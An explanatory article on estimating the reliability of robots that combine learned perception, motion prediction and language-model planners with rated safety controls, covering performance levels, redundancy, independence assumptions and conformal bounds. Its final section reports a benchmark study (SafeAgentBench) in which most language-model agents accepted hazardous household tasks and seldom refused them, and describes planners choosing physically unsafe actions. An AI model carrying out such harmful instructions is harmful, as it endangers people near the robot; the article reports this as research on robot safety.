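# How engineers assess the reliability of multi-component AI systems in robots that work near people, and how they judge redundancy

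## The robot, its components and what counts as a dangerous failure

Industrial robots used to work behind fences, but many now share the floor with people. One robot may now combine cameras, neural networks that find people in the images, a model that predicts where those people will walk, a language model that turns a spoken request into a plan, and conventional controllers that drive the motors. Assessing the reliability of such a machine means estimating how often the combination will fail in a way that can hurt someone. Engineers have decades of practice doing this for relays, valves and safety switches, whose failure rates they can measure on a test bench, but much less practice doing it for learned components.

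Designers rarely trust a single component to keep people safe. They add redundancy, a second component that should catch what the first one misses. If a camera system misses one person in a thousand and a laser scanner misses one in ten thousand, together they miss one in ten million only if they fail independently, i.e. if the camera system missing someone does not change the scanner's chance of missing the same person. Engineers need evidence to tell whether a given pair fails independently, and for AI components that evidence is often hard to get.

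### A robot that fetches things

Our example is a wheeled robot with one arm that fetches items in a workshop where a dozen people walk about. A technician asks it for the torque wrench from rack four. A language model, the planner, turns the request into steps: drive to the rack, pick up the wrench, drive back, hand it over. A camera-based person detector marks people in each video frame, and a motion predictor estimates where each person will be over the next second or two. A decision module uses these estimates to set how fast the robot may move and when the gripper may let go during the handover. A motion controller converts the module's output into motor currents. A safety laser scanner sweeps a flat beam at shin height and can stop the robot without any input from the other software. A human supervisor watches the workshop with an emergency-stop button in reach.

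Any of these parts can fail. Most failures are safe, meaning that they only stop or spoil the work. A failure is dangerous if it leaves a person exposed to a hazard that the system should have prevented.

| Component | A safe failure | A dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| Person detector | Marks a coat stand as a person, so the robot slows down | Misses someone crouching behind a trolley |
| Motion predictor | Forecasts a step into the robot's path that never comes | Forecasts that a walking person will stop, and she walks on |
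| Language-model planner | Sends the robot to the wrong rack | Plans to hand over a knife blade first |
| Decision module | Keeps the robot at a crawl in an empty hall | Allows full speed next to a person |
| Motion controller | Shuts down on an internal error | Drives faster than the commanded speed |
| Safety laser scanner | Stops the robot because of dust | Reports a clear field while someone stands in it |
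| Supervisor | Presses the button for no reason | Looks away at the wrong moment |

Whether a failure is safe or dangerous depends on the hazard, so the same event can be either. Stopping is harmless in an open aisle but dangerous if the arm is pinning someone's hand to a bench, and a legged robot that loses power falls over. Safe failures can also lead to dangerous ones. If dust stops the robot twenty times a shift, somebody will eventually tape over the scanner. The current machinery standard for safety controls requires designers to minimise any motivation to defeat a safety function, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers.

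### Reliability, safety and two ways of failing

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its specification requires, for a stated time and under stated conditions. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and counts a system as safe when that risk is below what society tolerates in the given setting. A robot that delivers every wrench on time but hits someone's ankle once a month is reliable but unsafe, while one that never leaves its charging dock is safe but unreliable. Even a high overall success rate for the fetching robot therefore doesn't show how many of the remaining failures belong in the right-hand column of the table.

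Engineers also classify failures by origin. Random hardware failures, such as a contact welding shut or a transistor burning out, come from wear, heat and chance. They happen at unpredictable times but at fairly steady rates, and replacing the part fixes them. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design, software or training, and they recur whenever the same conditions recur. If the person detector misses a crouching figure in grey overalls, it will miss the same image every time, and so will a new copy of the detector. The frequency of such a failure depends on how often people crouch in grey overalls in that workshop. Engineers call the situations a system encounters in use, and how often each occurs, its operational profile.

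Nothing in the detector has broken when it misses that figure. Automotive engineers have a separate standard for such cases, ISO 21448, which the National Academies describe as covering risks that arise when a system operates as intended but meets a situation beyond its capabilities. Machinery engineers mostly guard against systematic failures through procedures such as reviews, staged testing and documented changes. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, adds an explicit requirement for a functional safety plan. DGUV notes that the standard's software chapter contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence.

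The unit of measurement can also mislead if it doesn't suit how often a safety function is needed. For a function that runs continuously or is needed often, engineers count dangerous failures per hour of operation. The usual symbol is $PFH_D$, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. (The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 shortens the symbol to PFH and calls the quantity an average frequency; DGUV reports no technical change.) For a protective device that sits idle most of the time, the natural measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the device fails when needed. ISO 13849-1 covers only functions needed more than once a year and refers designers to IEC 61508 for functions needed less often.

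Converting between the two measures takes one extra number. For a component whose misses depend on the situation, the failure rate per hour is the chance of failure per demand times the number of demands per hour. For a part that breaks silently and stays broken until someone tests it, the extra number is the interval between tests. Suppose the contact behind the supervisor's button welds shut at an invented rate of $10^{-6}$ per hour, and staff test it once a year. If it breaks during the year, it will on average have been useless for half a year before the test, so the chance that it fails on a randomly timed press is about $10^{-6} \times 8760 / 2$, or 1 in 230. Monthly tests would reduce this to about 1 in 2,700.

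### Series, parallel and voting

To deliver the wrench, the robot needs the planner, the detector, the predictor, the decision module and the motion controller all to do their jobs. Components that must all work are in series, whatever the wiring looks like, and their chances of success multiply:

$$R = r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_n$$

With invented values of 0.97 for the planner, 0.995 for the detector, 0.99 each for the predictor and the decision module and 0.999 for the controller, the product is 0.945, which is lower than the value for any single component. When the failure chances are small, simply adding them gives nearly the same result. Here the sum is 0.03 + 0.005 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.056, and the exact failure chance is 0.055. Failure rates per hour also add, so three subsystems with an invented rate of $4 \times 10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour each make a chain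 with a rate of $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$.

Redundant channels are in parallel. A channel is one complete path from sensing to action that can carry out a safety function alone, and a safety function is one whose failure immediately raises the risk of injury, such as stopping when a person comes close. If either of two channels can stop the robot, the stop fails only when both fail, so here the chances of failure multiply:

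$$Q = q_1 \times q_2$$

In an invented example, a robot's camera path misses one approach in 1,000 and its scanner path misses one in 10,000. If the misses are independent, the probability that both paths miss the same approach is $10^{-7}$. But if both paths end at the same brake, and the brake fails once in 100,000 stops, the brake is in series with both and contributes $10^{-5}$, a hundred times as much as the two sensing paths together. The robot then has duplicate sensing but only one channel, because a channel must be complete and these two paths share a brake.

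Requiring only one alarm for a stop has a price in false stops, which is why designers sometimes use three detectors and let the majority decide. Two-out-of-three voting gives the wrong answer when exactly two detectors are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or when all three are:

$$Q = 3q^2(1-q) + q^3 = 3q^2 - 2q^3$$

Suppose each detector misses one person in 100 and also raises a false alarm in one empty scene in 100, again with invented figures.

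| Arrangement | Missed people | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two detectors, either one stops the robot | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 50 |
| Two detectors, both must agree to stop it | about 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three detectors, two must agree to stop it | about 1 in 3,400 | about 1 in 3,400 |

Majority voting among three detectors misses about three times as many people as letting either of two detectors stop the robot, but it almost eliminates false stops. Voting improves on a single detector only when each detector is right more often than wrong. In a scene so hard that each detector misses a person with probability 0.6, the majority misses that person with probability 0.65.

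All of these products assume that failures are independent. The assumption matters little for a series chain, because the sum of the failure chances is an upper limit on the chance that any component fails, whether or not the failures are independent. It matters much more for parallel channels. The two sensing paths above could in principle fail together as often as the better one fails alone, once in 10,000 approaches, which is 1,000 times the rate given by the product.

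### Performance levels

Machine builders rate a safety function by its performance level, or PL, from a to e. ISO 13849-1 ties each level to a range of $PFH_D$. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* and Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*, guides from two makers of safety equipment, give the same ranges, which Keyence takes from the standard's 2006 edition. The right-hand column below applies them to an invented fleet of 1,000 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year.

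| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour ($PFH_D$) | Dangerous failures per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | $10^{-5}$ to below $10^{-4}$ | 40 to 400 |
| b | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to below $10^{-5}$ | 12 to 40 |
| c | $10^{-6}$ to below $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 4 to 12 |
| d | $10^{-7}$ to below $10^{-6}$ | 0.4 to 4 |
| e | $10^{-8}$ to below $10^{-7}$ | 0.04 to 0.4 |

In this table, a dangerous failure means the loss of the safety function. It can injure someone only if they are in the robot's way before anyone notices the loss.

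Each of the three subsystems in the series example, at $4 \times 10^{-7}$, would fall in the range for PL d, but their sum falls in the range for PL c. A detector with a high percentage accuracy can still fall outside the table. Suppose people cross the fetching robot's path five times an hour and its detector catches 99.99% of crossings, missing one in 10,000. It then misses $5 \times 10^{-4}$ crossings per hour, five times the upper edge of the worst grade. To get below the upper edge of PL d, it would have to miss fewer than one crossing in five million. The comparison is rough, since a performance level involves more than a rate and many missed crossings would end without contact, but the detector's miss rate is 500 times the upper edge of PL d.

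A failure rate of $10^{-8}$ per hour is too low to measure by waiting for failures, so engineers work out the rating from four inputs. Keyence's *PL Parameters* lists these as category, mean time to dangerous failure, diagnostic coverage and common-cause failure.

The category (B, 1, 2, 3 or 4) describes the architecture and how it behaves when a fault occurs. Categories B and 1 have a single channel. Category 2 adds equipment that tests the channel. It must run the test either at least 100 times as often as the safety function is needed, or whenever the function is needed, in time to prevent the hazard. A category 3 design still performs the safety function after any single fault, usually because it has two channels. A category 4 design must also perform it after undetected faults have accumulated.

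Mean time to dangerous failure, $MTTF_D$, describes the quality of the parts in each channel. Engineers calculate it from a failure rate for electronics and from a count of switching cycles for parts that wear out. For example, the maker of a contactor, a heavy relay that cuts power to the motors, might state that a tenth of the units fail within a million cycles. If nobody knows what share of those failures is dangerous, the convention that DGUV describes is to assume half, so a tenth of the units will have failed dangerously by two million cycles. At 80,000 cycles a year, that takes 25 years. If a tenth of the units fail dangerously in 25 years at a constant rate, the mean time to dangerous failure is roughly 250 years, which is a rate of about $4.6 \times 10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour. The 250 years only express a rate, and maintenance staff should replace the contactor after 25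 years.

Diagnostic coverage is the fraction of dangerous failures that the system's own checks detect. Keyence classes coverage below 60% as none, from 60% up to 90% as low, from 90% up to 99% as medium, and 99% or more as high. The coverage credited to a check also depends on how often it runs. For some kinds of monitoring, DGUV mentions full credit of 99% only if a test happens at least monthly, and no credit if it happens less than once a year.

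The remaining input is resistance to common-cause failures, which designers assess with a points score. It is the only input that covers whether two channels might fail together. For standard architectures, the standard provides figures that convert these inputs into a $PFH_D$. DGUV explains that these figures come from Markov models, which track the probability over time that a system is intact, degraded or failed.

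### A conventional rating, worked through

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), who work at Siemens, give a complete example in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. As a benchmark for their humanoid, they cite the company's published calculation for an ordinary emergency stop, which cuts the power to a machine. The stop function has three subsystems. Detection is the emergency-stop device, with duplicate contacts that a safety input module compares. Evaluation is a safety controller with its input and output modules. Reaction is a pair of contactors, either of which can cut the power, with monitoring to reveal one that sticks.

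| Subsystem | $PFH_D$ under ISO 13849-1 |
|---|---|
| Detection | $9.06 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| Evaluation | $5.00 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Reaction | $1.45 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Total | $7.35 \times 10^{-9}$ |

The evaluation figure is the sum of $2 \times 10^{-9}$ for the processor and its safe communication, $1 \times 10^{-9}$ for the input module and $2 \times 10^{-9}$ for the output module. Electronics account for about two thirds of the overall total, and moving parts for less than a third. The total is rated PL e, the highest grade, although it lies slightly below the lower edge of the PL e range. In the invented fleet of 1,000 robots, it would mean one dangerous failure in about 34 years.

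Siemens rated the hardware behind the $7.35 \times 10^{-9}$ figure under a parallel standard, IEC 62061, and obtained $1.24 \times 10^{-8}$, two thirds more. The results for individual subsystems differ further. Under IEC 62061, the contactors come out five times worse and the emergency-stop device more than seven times better. A third part of ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems*, which offers new formulas for designs with one and two channels, notes that estimation methods can produce different values. Both totals meet the top requirement for machinery in their respective standards, so the difference changes nothing in practice, but it suggests reading such numbers as orders of magnitude.

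What the calculation includes matters more than its numerical precision. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2023) defines the safety-related part of a control system as starting where the safety input originates and ending at the output of the elements that switch the power, such as the main contacts of a contactor. This excludes the supervisor who has to notice the danger and reach the button, as well as the person detector, the predictor, the planner and the decision module. Ding and colleagues drew the same boundary in their test cell. They did not rely on the robot's lidar-based obstacle stop in their safety argument, because nobody had established its performance level, diagnostic coverage or independence from the rest of the system.

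### How the standards let robots and people share space

The obvious standard for the fetching robot is ISO 10218, which covers the safety of industrial robots and which ISO revised in 2025. In Part 2, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), ISO deliberately avoids the term "collaborative robot", because only an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece and task, can count as collaborative. For example, a robot arm that is gentle when it holds a sponge may be dangerous when it holds a scalpel.

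The text has clauses for three kinds of collaborative application. In hand-guided control, a person steers the arm directly. Speed and separation monitoring keeps a protective distance between robot and person, and slows or stops the robot as the gap closes. Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps it below biomechanical limits, with separate values for a brief bump and for clamping. In an older arrangement, the robot holds still under supervision while a person is close. The text now calls this monitored standstill and lists it among the general safety functions.

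Distance monitoring shows why response time belongs in the specification of a safety function. The formula that Ding and colleagues take from ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective devices, is

$$S = K \times T + C$$

where $K$ is the speed of approach, fixed at 1.6 metres per second for a walking person, $T$ the total time from detection to standstill, and $C$ an allowance for how far a body part can intrude before the device responds. With an invented $T$ of 0.6 seconds, the person covers 0.96 metres. If the robot is itself driving towards her at 1 metre per second, the gap shrinks by up to another 0.6 metres. Let the detector take 0.3 seconds longer, and the required distance grows by as much as 0.78 metres. A detector that recognises the person correctly but late has failed dangerously all the same.

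The older ISO 10218 required PL d with a category 3 architecture for almost all safety functions. SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* reports that the revision sets a level for each safety function according to its risk. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* explains that the revision also no longer requires category 3 if the failure rate is low enough, so the company's engineers wonder whether single-channel safety designs will follow. For a new class of very weak robots, the requirement usually drops to PL b, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy.

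The fetching robot only partly fits this framework. ISO 10218-2 applies to workplaces closed to the public, so it would not cover the same machine in a supermarket. It also leaves out the driving hazards of an arm on a mobile platform; a separate standard, ISO 3691-4, covers driverless industrial trucks. The robot cannot keep a protective distance while handing a wrench to the technician, so it must then stand still or limit its force. Limiting force does not protect the technician from a knife handed over blade first. If a rated safety controller enforces the speed and force limits, and the decision module only chooses a value beneath them, a bad choice mostly just wastes time. If the robot relies on the decision module's output to keep the arm slow, the module is part of the safety function, and both it and the camera system that supplies its information need a performance level.

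## Estimating how often perception and motion prediction fail dangerously

To give the camera system a performance level, an engineer has to know how many dangerous failures it produces per hour of operation. Benchmarks for person detectors usually measure the share of people the detector finds in a set of labelled images, which is not an hourly failure rate.

### From missed people to failures per hour

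*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) uses a short calculation to relate a detector's miss rate in test frames to a limit on dangerous failures per hour. The detector, under development at Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, watches a robot arm through three ceiling cameras. It should stop the arm when a person comes near but not when a driverless vehicle passes. The target was PL b, i.e. fewer than $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour. In 2,520 test frames, the detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled people, about a quarter. The team therefore considered pooling nine consecutive frames, so that the arm stops if the detector finds the person in at least one of them. A failure then takes nine misses in a row, and $0.2518^9$ is about $4 \times 10^{-6}$, which is below $10^{-5}$.

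This compares a probability per nine frames with a limit per hour. If the cameras deliver 25 frames a second, an hour contains 10,000 stretches of nine frames. With someone constantly in view, the detector would then miss that person for a full stretch about 0.04 times an hour, which is 4,000 times the limit. This part of the problem is easy to fix by using fifteen frames instead of nine, but the delay would then be up to 0.6 seconds, in which a walking person covers almost a metre.

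The independence assumption is harder to fix. Kurzidem and colleagues point out that the calculation works only if the frames are statistically independent, which means the detector can have no systematic errors. They describe several such errors, which can occur when people bend down to tie a shoe, carry a box that hides most of their body, or wear unusual clothing such as a fire-protection suit. Tying a shoe takes perhaps five seconds, or 125 frames, and a detector that misses the person in the first frame will probably miss them in most of the others. A miss rate of 25% could mean that the detector misses each person in a random quarter of the frames, or that it never detects a quarter of the people. The benchmark figure is the same in both cases, but pooling frames helps only in the first.

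The 25% is also a poor estimate of the miss rate in an ordinary shift, because the team looked for scenes that are difficult for detectors. The same detector would have a different miss rate in a workplace with a different operational profile. Benchmarks can equally overstate a detector's reliability, since most training and test images show people standing or walking upright.

Another weakness of accuracy figures is that they mix dangerous errors with safe ones. *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, a bachelor's thesis by Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026), reports up to 97% accuracy for a camera system that decides who may enter a hazardous area. Its accuracy falls equally whether it wrongly lets someone in, which is dangerous, or wrongly keeps someone out, which is a nuisance. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration*,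 by Amaya-Mejía, Duque-Suárez and colleagues (2022), describes a camera system built to slow or stop a small robot arm, for which the risk assessment required PL c. Over 900 frames of video, its accuracy for the zone closest to the arm was 97.9%, but that figure includes people correctly placed outside the zone. The system found 91.5% of the people inside the zone, so it missed about one in twelve where the arm should have stopped.

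Most misses harm nobody. Suppose the fetching robot's detector misses a person in one frame out of 1,000 (an invented figure) and someone is in view half the time. At 25 frames a second, that makes 45 misses an hour. Many might last only one frame or involve someone at the far end of the hall. A miss can hurt someone only if it lasts long enough to matter while the robot is moving and the person is in its way. An engineer therefore needs to estimate both how likely a miss is and how likely it is to end in contact.

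Engineers can avoid the problem of counting failures per frame by counting them per task. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for a proximity alert for taxiing aircraft. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, to derive a target for the learned component that has to recognise a certain sign. The target is $2 \times 10^{-4}$ malfunctions per taxi operation, so a sign missed for fifty frames in a row can count as one failure. Engineers still have to show that the detector meets this target.

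### A margin around every joint

In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) attempt that step for a camera system that guards a robot arm, and calculate a $PFH_D$. Two cameras film the person at 25 frames a second. In each image, a neural network locates 13 joints and estimates how uncertain each position is. Triangulation between the two views gives each joint's position in space and a covariance matrix, which describes how large the error is likely to be in each direction. Another network uses the last 50 poses (two seconds of movement) to predict the next ten (0.4 seconds), with a covariance matrix for every joint.

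Networks often misjudge their own uncertainty, so Thumm and colleagues correct it with conformal prediction, a method that uses errors on known cases to set a margin for new ones. In the split-conformal version, the engineer keeps some recordings out of the training and runs the finished network on them. For each joint and each predicted moment, every one of these calibration cases gets a score:

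$$A = \frac{\lVert p - \hat{p} \rVert}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(C)}}$$

Here $p$ is the joint's true position, $\hat{p}$ the predicted one, and $\lambda_{\max}(C)$ the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, so the denominator is the predicted standard deviation in the most uncertain direction. A score of 3 means that the joint was three of these standard deviations away from the prediction. The engineer sorts the $n$ scores and picks the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\alpha$, with

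$$k = \lceil (1-\epsilon)(n+1) \rceil$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated miss rate. In operation, the pipeline draws a sphere of radius $\alpha\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(C)}$ around each predicted joint position.

If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that reordering them all would not change their joint probability, then its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores. The chance that it exceeds the threshold is therefore at most $\epsilon$, regardless of how the network works or whether its errors follow a bell curve. Thumm and colleagues chose $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, which requires at least 9,999 calibration cases, because with fewer the formula gives a rank larger than the number of calibration scores.

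The guarantee is an average over all situations. If people crouch in one case out of 1,000, the spheres can miss a joint in a tenth of the crouching cases and still meet the overall target of one in 10,000. The guarantee also applies to each joint at each moment separately. A prediction for 13 joints at ten moments has 130 spheres, and the chance that at least one misses can be much higher than one in 10,000.

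### Unfamiliar inputs and the final check

A guarantee that assumes exchangeability no longer holds when the input differs from the calibration data. The pipeline therefore includes two detectors of unfamiliar inputs, one for images and one for the history of poses. Each computes a score from the network's gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the network's parameters changed slightly. Inputs that score above a threshold are flagged as unfamiliar. Thumm and colleagues set the threshold so that about a tenth of ordinary inputs are also flagged.

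Even if only 5% of images exceeded the threshold, 92.3% of 50-pose histories would contain at least one unfamiliar image, so discarding all such histories would make the robot useless. The pipeline instead replaces the pose from each unfamiliar image with the pose it had predicted for that moment. It accepts a new motion prediction only if the last three poses came from images. Otherwise, it continues with the old prediction, which gets shorter with every frame. Compared with requiring all 50 poses to come from familiar images, this reduced the share of unusable histories by 24% and raised the average position error by 1.9%. Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that the conformal calibration does not cover these reused predictions.

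There is little evidence that the detectors recognise the unfamiliar inputs that matter. Thumm and colleagues tested the image detector on pictures of tigers and the motion detector on movements with shuffled frames. Both did almost perfectly, but a worker in a fire-protection suit is harder to recognise as unfamiliar than a tiger. In the main experiment, filtering out the inputs that the detectors flagged as unfamiliar removed only 2 of the 436 failed predictions.

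The spheres then go to SARA shield, a program that checks each movement of the robot in advance. Every 4 milliseconds, it adds a braking manoeuvre to the next step of the planned movement and computes the space the arm would sweep before stopping. It also encloses the person in capsules, which connect neighbouring joints and allow for the thickness of the body. If the swept space does not overlap the capsules, the robot takes the step. Otherwise, it follows the last movement that passed the check, which ends in a stop. Because the robot starts from standstill, it always has a verified way to stop, provided the person stays inside the capsules.

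### From prediction errors to contacts per hour

Thumm and colleagues call it a prediction failure, $F$, if any joint leaves its sphere at any of the predicted moments. A dangerous failure, $D$, is a contact between robot and person although the shield had passed the movement. While every joint stays inside its sphere, the shield's check rules out contact, so $D$ cannot happen without $F$. With $N_h$ checks per hour, this gives

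$$PFH_D = N_h \, P(F) \, P(D \mid F)$$

At one check every 4 milliseconds, $N_h$ is 900,000. Multiplying by the number of checks counts a single long-lasting error many times, so it overestimates the rate of dangerous failures. Correlation in time therefore doesn't make this estimate unsafe, although it invalidated the nine-frame calculation.

It does matter for the estimate of $P(F)$, which Thumm and colleagues obtain by running the pipeline over test recordings and counting failures. Consecutive test windows share 49 of their 50 input poses, so 1,000 windows contain far less information than 1,000 separate movements. The correction replaces the number of windows $N$ with an effective sample size:

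$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{2L}, \qquad L = 1 + 2\sum_{l \geq 1} \rho_l$$

Here $\rho_l$ is the correlation between failures $l$ windows apart. The factor of 2 appears because the dataset contains every recording twice, at slightly shifted times. If $L$ were 20, 40,000 windows would count as 1,000, and the number of observed failures would also be divided by 40.

They estimated $P(D \mid F)$ by simulation. They took the failed predictions, placed the person at a random position and orientation around the robot, started a recorded pick-and-place movement at a random point, and checked whether the person and robot touched. They ran this $2.65 \times 10^{11}$ times and found four contacts.

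Both estimates need a safety margin for luck, and the Clopper-Pearson limit supplies it. After $k$ events in $n$ trials, it is the highest probability at which a count of $k$ or fewer would still turn up with some small chosen chance. Thumm and colleagues wanted 99.999% confidence for the product, so they allowed each limit a chance of about 5 in a million. At that level, four observed contacts have to count as about 21.5, which puts $P(D \mid F)$ below $8.1 \times 10^{-11}$. The limit for $P(F)$ is $1.3 \times 10^{-2}$, and the product is

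$$900{,}000 \times 1.3 \times 10^{-2} \times 8.1 \times 10^{-11} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{-7}$$

dangerous failures per hour, just inside the range for PL d.

Thumm and colleagues ran the same test on three alternatives. The first follows ISO 13855 and assumes every joint can move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction from its last measured position. The second sets a single, stricter conformal threshold that has to hold for all joints and moments of a prediction at once. The third uses the network's covariances without calibration, as if the errors followed a bell curve.

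| Method | Median volume of a predicted set (m³) | Upper limit on $P(F)$ | Simulated contacts | Upper limit on $PFH_D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13855 model | 0.686 | $2.87 \times 10^{-3}$ | 0 | $1.62 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Conformal, one threshold for the whole prediction | 0.413 | $4.62 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0 | $1.91 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Conformal, a threshold per joint and moment | 0.090 | $1.30 \times 10^{-2}$ | 4 | $9.50 \times 10^{-7}$ |
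| No calibration | 0.011 | $1.80 \times 10^{-1}$ | 24,722 | $1.61 \times 10^{-2}$ |

Without calibration, the limit on the failure rate is about one contact in 62 hours, 17,000 times higher than with it. The main method's sets are 7.6 times smaller than those of the ISO 13855 model, so the arm can keep working with a person closer by, but its limit on the failure rate is about six times higher. The single strict threshold looks like the better choice for safety. Its limit is 50 times lower than the main method's, and its sets are still typically smaller than the ISO model's, although its largest ones are about twice as big.

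### How far the bound carries over to a workshop

Predictions fail in up to 1.3% of checks, which is not rare. The product is small almost entirely because $P(D \mid F)$, the probability that a failed prediction leads to contact, is tiny, and that probability was estimated from simulated placements.

Exchangeability is the assumption that matters least. Thumm and colleagues used Human3.6M, a public dataset of human movements recorded by motion capture. They trained on five people, calibrated on half of a sixth person's recordings, and tested on a seventh person. The spheres should have missed 1 joint position in 10,000 but missed 1.6 in 10,000, so the calibration person and the test person were probably not quite exchangeable. But the estimate of $P(F)$ comes from failures counted on the test recordings, so it would hold even if the calibration had been poor. The estimate does require the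 test recordings to resemble what the robot will encounter.

The evidence here is weak because all test recordings show one person. The effective sample size corrects for windows that overlap in time, but not for the missing variety between people. With a sample of one person, no statistical limit can give 99.999% confidence about a workforce. The simulation has the same problem, because its $2.65 \times 10^{11}$ placements replay the same few hundred failed predictions, each about 600 million times. The Clopper-Pearson limit accounts for chance in where the simulated person stood. A different person might have produced a kind of error that the simulation did not contain, such as an arm that swings half a metre out of its sphere. Thumm and colleagues restrict their claim to their own test distribution and name a larger, more diverse set of motions as future work.

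They also removed all test data in which a body part moved faster than 2 metres per second, to match the assumption in ISO 13855. A hand reaching to catch a falling wrench can move faster than that. The pipeline also assumes that exactly one person is present throughout, so it doesn't account for people who walk into view or for the other eleven people in the fetching robot's workshop.

Random placement brings in two further assumptions, one of which is about exposure. In the simulation, the person is always within 10 metres of the robot but is in its path for only 2.3 minutes per hour. If the contact rate grows in proportion to the time spent in the path, about seven more seconds per hour would raise the bound above the limit for PL d, and a total of 23 minutes per hour would put it in the range for PL b. People who work at the same bench as a robot could easily reach 23 minutes.

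The other assumption is that a prediction is as likely to fail next to the robot as anywhere else. This is doubtful because, close to the robot, the arm can block a camera's view, and people bend, reach and hold things in front of their bodies. Amaya-Mejía and colleagues' system did better near the arm, detecting 91.5% of people in the zone next to it and only 57.4% in the outermost zone, where the depth camera had no data at the edges of the image. With other cameras the pattern could reverse. If predictions failed ten times as often in the robot's path as assumed in the simulation, the bound would be almost ten times too low. Recordings of people working at a real robot would settle the question, and they would be much more useful than further simulated placements. Thumm and colleagues tested the pipeline on a real arm, which always stopped before the person could reach it, but they don't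 report the number of trials, and they used a single depth camera instead of the stereo pair.

Speed is a smaller unresolved problem. The pipeline's median processing time was 66 milliseconds on a powerful desktop computer, longer than the 40 milliseconds between frames. The detector of unfamiliar images took more than half of that time. Thumm and colleagues leave real-time guarantees to future work.

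### What a performance level would still require

Thumm and colleagues call their bound "necessary but not sufficient" for PL d, even if every assumption holds, because PL d requires more than a low failure rate. Their pipeline has a single channel with no spare hardware, so it cannot meet category 3 by itself. The revised ISO 10218 waives category 3 only if the failure rate is low enough, and the rate here has little room left. The bound covers only wrong predictions. The cameras, computer and brakes can also fail, and the PL d limit of $10^{-6}$ per hour leaves only $5 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour for all of their failures combined.

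The emergency-stop chain that Ding and colleagues cite, at $7.35 \times 10^{-9}$, would fit into that remainder, but a certified sensor might not. Automation World's *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation* reports on an ultrasonic sensor that detects people in three dimensions and has a PL d rating. Its maker puts the probability of a dangerous failure below $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, an upper limit three times the remainder. Sonair's chief executive presents the sensor as a complement to cameras "where they fall short", and the company claims that no combination of camera and AI currently offers a certified backstop of this kind.

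Companies are nevertheless moving learned detection towards certification. In June 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA announced a safety platform for robots that includes a design for detecting people with cameras mounted around a worksite. If a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs, blocked cameras or failing light, it returns control to the robot's own safety sensors. TÜV Rheinland, a certification company, has inspected the safety concept for one use, loading trailers with driverless forklifts. Agility, which makes a humanoid robot, is having its own person detection inspected on the same platform before it seeks certification. NVIDIA's announcement includes no failure rate for the detection.

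The forklift example shows why engineers would want that number. Inside a trailer, the forklift's own sensors wrongly register walls and cargo as obstacles and keep stopping it, so the system turns off their protection while the cameras detect nobody in the loading area. If the cameras miss a worker and the monitor accepts the scene as normal, the forklift keeps driving with that protection off.

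## Estimating how often language, planning and decision modules fail, and how errors travel between modules

Even if the fetching robot's detector never missed anyone, the robot could still hand someone a knife blade-first. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes action safety, which means keeping within limits on distance, speed and force, from decision safety, which means choosing an appropriate thing to do. A scanner and a force limiter cover only action safety.

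### How a planner goes wrong

The planner can cause trouble in at least five ways. The simplest is a misheard or ambiguous request. A robot might mishear "rack four" as "rack five" over the noise of a compressor, which usually just wastes a trip. An ambiguous request like "Put it down there" is riskier if the planner picks the top of a stepladder that a colleague is about to move.

The planner can also rely on wrong information about the scene. If its last image of the bench is a minute old, it may have the arm pull the wrench out from under a gearbox that someone has since propped on it.

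A harmless request can still lead to a physically unsafe plan, as with the knife. Song, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models*, warn that plans written by language models can sound plausible but violate limits on geometry, joint movement or contact. Some hazards appear only after the robot has started. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes household tests in which the robot has to deal with such a hazard and then finish the job, so refusing the instruction would not help.

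The planner may also accept a harmful instruction, such as one to drive straight through a group of visitors because they will jump aside. It may also fail to stop and ask when it should. For example, when two people hold out a hand for the same wrench, it may simply send the arm towards the nearer one.

### Benchmarks of physical safety

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested how planners respond to harmful instructions by giving nine designs of language-model agent 450 hazardous household tasks in a simulator, plus 300 harmless ones for comparison. With GPT-4 as the language model, the most cautious design refused 10% of the hazardous tasks that came with explicit instructions, and six of the nine refused none. One design that refused none brought about the harmful result in only 16% of these tasks because it could carry out few of its plans, but that protection disappears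 as planners improve.

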